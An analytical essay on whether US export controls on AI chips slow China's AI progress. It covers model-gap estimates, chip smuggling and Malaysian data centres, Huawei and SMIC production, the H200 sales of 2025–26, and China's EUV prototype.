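Small measured gaps between American and Chinese AI have encouraged the critics. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent by October. Such figures are hard to interpret because the last few points on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered may take a long time to gain.

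Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat some of the best American models on many of the tests that Moonshot published. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks. Those figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. China may need longer than that to match the best current American model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scaling01's central estimates of the time needed were nine to eleven months.

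Kimi K3 did much worse than the top American models at hacking. It scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American government test (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

In late October, Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model is in the top ten. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Why are American large models ahead again?), notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. He thinks the new tests reveal differences that the old ones missed. If so,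 part of the apparent change since the summer comes from better measurement rather than from American labs pulling away. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind.

Most estimates given in months put the American lead at four to eleven months, at or below the low end of Allen's range of one to two years.

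### How much compute China had anyway

Chinese labs reached this position with a great deal of American hardware. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If a chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Public trade statistics account for at least $11 billion of this hardware in 2026. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, so Nanos, Patel and Sherman infer from the high average prices that many shipments were AI servers.

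The number of chips smuggled into China is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some chips there. McGuire (2026) complained in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang did not say how many. The Wall Street Journal saw records in which a Singapore company, Megaspeed, arranged to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, but the records do not show what arrived.

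Chinese companies could also use the chips legally without importing them, as Allen noted in 2023. Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies. Parekh writes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware there, and that Alibaba plans to use Nvidia servers at another Malaysian site. He argues that this loophole is a matter of policy rather than crime, since two administrations chose to leave it open. He is right about the law, but his point also weakens the evidence against Allen, because China achieved its results in these years while US policy let its largest companies rent the chips they could not buy.

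Commerce's rule against such renting took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, enough to repeat V3's final training run in five months. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licence list, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

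Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what strict enforcement could achieve. Under weaker enforcement, the United States would have six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. It would have twelve times as much if Washington stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew its licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. By the formula above, a sixfold gap corresponds to a lead of about eight months and a twelvefold gap to about eleven, so strict enforcement would add roughly three months.

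Whether three months matter depends on what American labs can do with them. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that the first country with such AI could gain a decisive lead. Huang expects a more gradual process, which would make a few months much less important.

### Weak effect or weak denial?

The small gap could mean that compute matters less than Allen believes, or that China had far more of it than Washington intended. The first explanation fits 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 each took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. DeepSeek could do that much with chips it had bought legally, so smuggling isn't needed to explain the final training runs. Smuggled chips may still have supplied compute for the experiments behind those runs, though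 distillation may have replaced some of the experiments.

The second explanation is stronger for 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Models of that size need more compute to train and run, and by 2026 Chinese companies had access to much more of it through Malaysia and smuggling. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute Kimi K3 took or where that compute came from.

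Records of individual training runs would be the best evidence. If they showed that a Chinese lab had matched the leading American models with few chips and without distillation, they would seriously weaken Allen's premise. Comparisons among Chinese labs would also help. If compute matters as much as he thinks, labs with large overseas data centres should consistently outperform equally skilled labs without them.

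The November rule offers another test. If it holds and compute is decisive, the gap should widen during 2027, and Chinese companies that relied on Malaysia should lose the most ground. They should also have more trouble serving their users, as DeepSeek did in 2025. If the gap stays the same even though Chinese companies have actually stopped getting the chips, that will be much stronger evidence for the critics than DeepSeek was.

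American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time, as 祁 notes, so a wider gap could have either cause. Comparing Chinese labs that never depended on overseas data centres with ByteDance and Alibaba could help separate the two. If those labs fall behind as quickly, the loss of distillation is the more likely reason. This comparison requires knowing which labs had which chips, and McGuire wants investigators to start by getting that information from Nvidia and its customers.

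## Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

A chip ban that holds back Chinese AI for a few years could still be a mistake if it leads China to make its own advanced chips sooner. Nvidia has pressed this argument hardest. In May 2025 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the export controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. By October he put the share at zero. Rhodium Group describes his position as a bet that China will stay dependent on American compute if Washington lets it buy.

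Nvidia profits if Washington believes this, but people who don't sell chips have reached similar conclusions. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. His first point is close to Allen's statement in March 2025 that controls could at best slow China down, but the two differ more over the drawbacks of that delay.

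### Customers, revenue and leverage

Chip factories improve by making chips, as engineers find the causes of defects, adjust the process and gradually raise the yield. Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS describes this happening at SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei. This complicates his case for controls, because a ban that sends Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei guarantees SMIC orders even while its yields are low, and SMIC improves by filling them.

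Washington's attempt in the early 2000s to limit China's access to high-performance processors is a loose precedent. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, the attempt gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

Critics also worry that the controls shrink American companies' research budgets. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue, and some of that money would have paid for developing better chips. But during the chip shortage, Nvidia could find other buyers for most of the chips China didn't get. The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment, because rivals in other countries can take their Chinese orders. Klement (2026) makes this complaint in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, citing a European Commission study in which China's share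 of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023 despite successive bans. But that figure covers every kind of chip and starts before the controls, so it is little evidence of whether China can make the chips that AI needs.

The argument about leverage is harder to answer. A threat to cut off supplies works only while the other side needs them, and carrying it out gives that side a reason to find substitutes. One contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a published debate, calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound" for this reason. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spent more than 25 years in the US government, adds that the problem grows with the number of products controlled. The Biden administration had promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on very few technologies. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues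 that the controls have gradually expanded to cover large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. If he is right, many more Chinese companies now have a reason to look for a domestic supplier.

### Wanting self-reliance and achieving it

Allen concedes much of this. He told the Senate in December 2025 that American controls, beginning with the ZTE ban in April 2018, had made "a massive impression" on China's political and business leaders. Xi Jinping and others treated the ban as a turning point in their speeches. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, said in May 2018 that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry.

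His best example is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of storage chips. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, and the company formed partnerships with several Chinese equipment makers.

Allen uses the case to show that a Chinese company may try to replace American suppliers whether or not Washington restricts it. But YMTC acted because what Washington had done to ZTE and Huawei made it fear future controls. So the case supports the critics' account of how the campaign started, though it supports Allen on what to do now, since a promise to leave YMTC alone would hardly have reassured it after 2018. Washington put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. Allen says that controls set back Chinese production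 of this kind of memory, though he isn't sure for how long. By 2025 YMTC was reportedly preparing to test a production line using only Chinese machines, and its early start in 2019 presumably helped.

Some supporters of the controls go further than Allen and deny that American policy caused the campaign at all. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that Xi's demand for self-reliance is longstanding Communist Party doctrine and predates the chip controls. China did set self-sufficiency targets for chips in 2015, three years before the US export ban on ZTE, but Allen's own evidence suggests that it pursued self-sufficiency much harder after the ban.

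Allen's main reply is that wanting self-reliance doesn't guarantee achieving it. He points to silicon solar cells. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make them, and China now dominates both products. Much of this equipment is a less sophisticated version of chipmaking equipment, and the Chinese company Naura makes both kinds. Allen thinks China has done better in solar equipment mostly because chipmaking machines are much harder to build.

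Something similar happened with electric cars. Tesla expanded heavily into manufacturing in China in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. By November 2024, its Shanghai factory was buying more than 95 percent of its parts in China. Those suppliers also serve Tesla's competitors, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees now work for rival Chinese firms, according to a New York Times report.

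These cases refute the idea that selling to China reliably keeps it dependent, but Allen admits they don't show that controls would have stopped China. Tesla is also a closer parallel to the equipment makers than to Nvidia. Tesla built a factory and trained a supply chain, whereas Nvidia would be selling finished chips. The equipment makers' engineers taught Chinese factories how to use their machines and, according to Allen's sources, sometimes did advanced manufacturing research for those factories.

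Allen also cites a September 2024 review by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that compared China's progress with its 2015 targets. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets in chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss them in equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the complexity of each market best predicts China's progress, and that China has not advanced fastest where the controls are strictest.

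That is useful evidence against the claim that controls always backfire. But Washington picked its chokepoints because few companies could do the work, so the most strictly controlled technologies also tend to be the hardest to develop, and the data cannot easily separate the two effects. Chinese equipment makers could also have sped up because of the controls and still missed a very ambitious target.

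There are signs that the controls have sped up Chinese self-reliance. Imran Khalid, in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), cites an analysis in the journal American Affairs which found that China's equipment industry had matured to a degree that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies. Such a rule guarantees Chinese equipment makers customers even if Washington relaxes its controls.

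### How many chips Huawei can make

If the controls had already made China's chip industry self-reliant, Huawei's output should show it. Allen's March 2025 report gave new information about that output, but nearly all of it came from people he did not name, so outsiders cannot check it.

Government officials told Allen that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies from TSMC. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, needs two, so Huawei had enough for a million chips. Industry sources said that about 75 percent survived packaging, the step that joins the dies to their memory, which leaves 750,000. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C ran trained models at about 60 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and was unattractive for training. For running trained models, the stockpile was therefore equivalent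 to roughly 450,000 H100s.

Huawei's other source was SMIC, which was making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, and one of Allen's sources said that only 20 percent, or 16, worked fully. The Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40 percent. Allen's sources rejected that figure, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that ran below full performance. Even 20 percent is not as bad as it sounds, since only about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's large chips were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020.

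Allen worked out what SMIC could do if it used all 50,000 wafers for Ascend chips:

50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20 percent ÷ 2 dies per chip = 400,000 chips a month

Packaging losses would reduce this to 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. Using the Financial Times's yield figure would double that.

Huawei doesn't publish its output, but actual production seems to have been far lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That would be a sixth of Allen's ceiling.

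Allen had warned that SMIC was unlikely to give all its capacity to Ascend chips, since Huawei also needs processors for phones, laptops and network equipment. But that can hardly explain the whole gap, because at Allen's yields, 600,000 chips would take 100,000 wafers, or two months of production at SMIC's target capacity. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that the bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of foreign memory, and Chinese makers were only beginning to replace it.

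Up to early 2025, Huawei's progress owed more to leaks in the controls than to Chinese replacements for foreign technology. TSMC made the 2 million dies, and most of the stockpiled memory came from Samsung. SMIC had Dutch lithography machines but was short of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, which Allen's sources said it got from three other Chinese factories. Two of these, SiEn and Pensun, had promised American sellers that they would make only older chips. They never put some of the machines to use, and SMIC took them over by early 2025. This helps Allen against the claim that the controls had already made China self-reliant, but it also reflects badly on the controls.

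Allen's account of SMIC's history is less consistent. He earlier placed SMIC at 14 nm in October 2022, but wrote in the March 2025 report that it had been making 7 nm chips since July 2021. If so, the October 2022 controls cannot have caused SMIC's move to 7 nm, and critics should not blame the controls for it. The 2020 restrictions might have contributed, because they left Huawei looking for a new manufacturer. The correction is also a reason to be cautious about every estimate of Chinese capacity, including the ones Allen now prefers.

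### Submarines and software

In his testimony, Allen asked the senators to imagine the United States selling nuclear submarines to China without restriction. He thinks this would obviously shrink the American lead in submarines. China would never expect the sales to last, so it would take the submarines apart, pass what it learned to its own shipyards and keep funding them. By the critics' logic, the lead should grow, because American shipyards would earn more money for research and Chinese shipyards would have fewer orders.

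He called the example extreme and applied it to chipmaking equipment, where it fits fairly well. A factory can take apart an etching machine and copy it, and meanwhile use it to make chips that compete with American ones.

The submarine comparison fits AI chips much less well. Huawei is already good at designing chips but lacks a factory that can make them well, and taking apart an Nvidia chip would not give it one. Nvidia's chips also become more useful as more programmers write for CUDA, whereas a submarine does not become more useful to its owner when other navies buy the same model. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) bases its case for selling on this difference. CUDA directly supports the frameworks that most AI developers use, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, directly supports Huawei's own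 framework. Developers who make the effort to leave CUDA may never go back, so on this view a ban risks losing Chinese developers for good.

Allen's own research supports the premise. He reported that even Huawei's employees had found CANN "difficult and unstable to use", and that DeepSeek thought CANN would take years to become a real alternative. Google, despite its wealth, needed two to three years to get much benefit from moving its AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own.

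In August 2025, however, Allen said that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia" if Washington had never restricted it (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Huawei would have had access to TSMC's factories and would also have benefited from Beijing's order that government agencies drop foreign technology. A supplier's software helps it keep customers who are free to choose, but helps much less when their government has decided they should stop buying from it.

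### What happened when Washington allowed sales

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but much stronger than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China before. TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* cites reports that Huawei's progress, particularly a system that links 384 of its 910C chips, influenced the decision. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) media briefing, a speaker replied that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years.

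Triolo thought that both sides exaggerated. He told Kuo (2025), in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, that the sales would let some Chinese developers keep using American technology but would not give China a strategic advantage in AI. In August, when the chip in question was the weaker H20, Allen had said it was "crystal clear" that the best Chinese AI companies thought buying H20s would help them. He questioned whether a country in a race should provide that help, an objection that applies more strongly to a better chip.

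In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued its rule capping exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that cap at about 890,000 chips. Beijing then blocked the imports. Allen discussed both decisions that month in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*, an episode of his podcast.

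Washington kept approving sales, and by the end of May it had cleared 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). But very few arrived, and Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some under case-by-case licences, but the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

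By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. That division makes sense for Beijing because Huawei's chips are weakest in training, while inference gives Huawei a large market in which to improve.

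Huang was right that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that needs no special permission from Washington. But Beijing passed up most of the H200s during a shortage so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers, which is roughly what one would expect from Allen's submarine argument.

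Critics can answer that Washington made the offer after more than seven years of restrictions, when Beijing had good reason to think a later president might withdraw it. China might have stayed dependent if the United States had never imposed the restrictions. Nobody can test that now, and the argument gives little support to selling more chips today, because Beijing already distrusts Washington.

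### China's attempt at EUV

Much of Allen's confidence rests on China's lack of EUV lithography. In the March 2025 report he wrote that China had "no credible near-term path" to EUV and would probably stay at 7 nm, or perhaps a flawed 5 nm, for many years. He also quoted the head of ASML, who thought the EUV export ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. But Allen took China's own efforts seriously. He described Huawei research sites in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The Shanghai site was costing $1.66 billion and employed many veterans of foreign chip companies.

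In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, at about the time Allen was writing, with help from former ASML engineers. Kuo said that China had "cracked" ASML's EUV technology, which goes too far, because Reuters reported that the machine had produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019. China should need less time, since it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it before. But it still has to make a machine that runs reliably all day and replace the specialised mirrors and light sources that ASML buys from suppliers.

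SMIC has meanwhile improved its chipmaking slightly without EUV. Also in December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's newest phone processor on a process more advanced than its 7 nm one, though less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. This looks like the flawed 5 nm process that Allen had considered possible.

Over the next few years, Chinese chip production may matter more than American enforcement. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict controls the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly, but only five times as much if it grows quickly. At Allen's growth rates, those ratios are leads of about 13 and seven months. The difference of roughly six months is twice what strict enforcement would add to the lead in 2027, based on Rhodium's figures.
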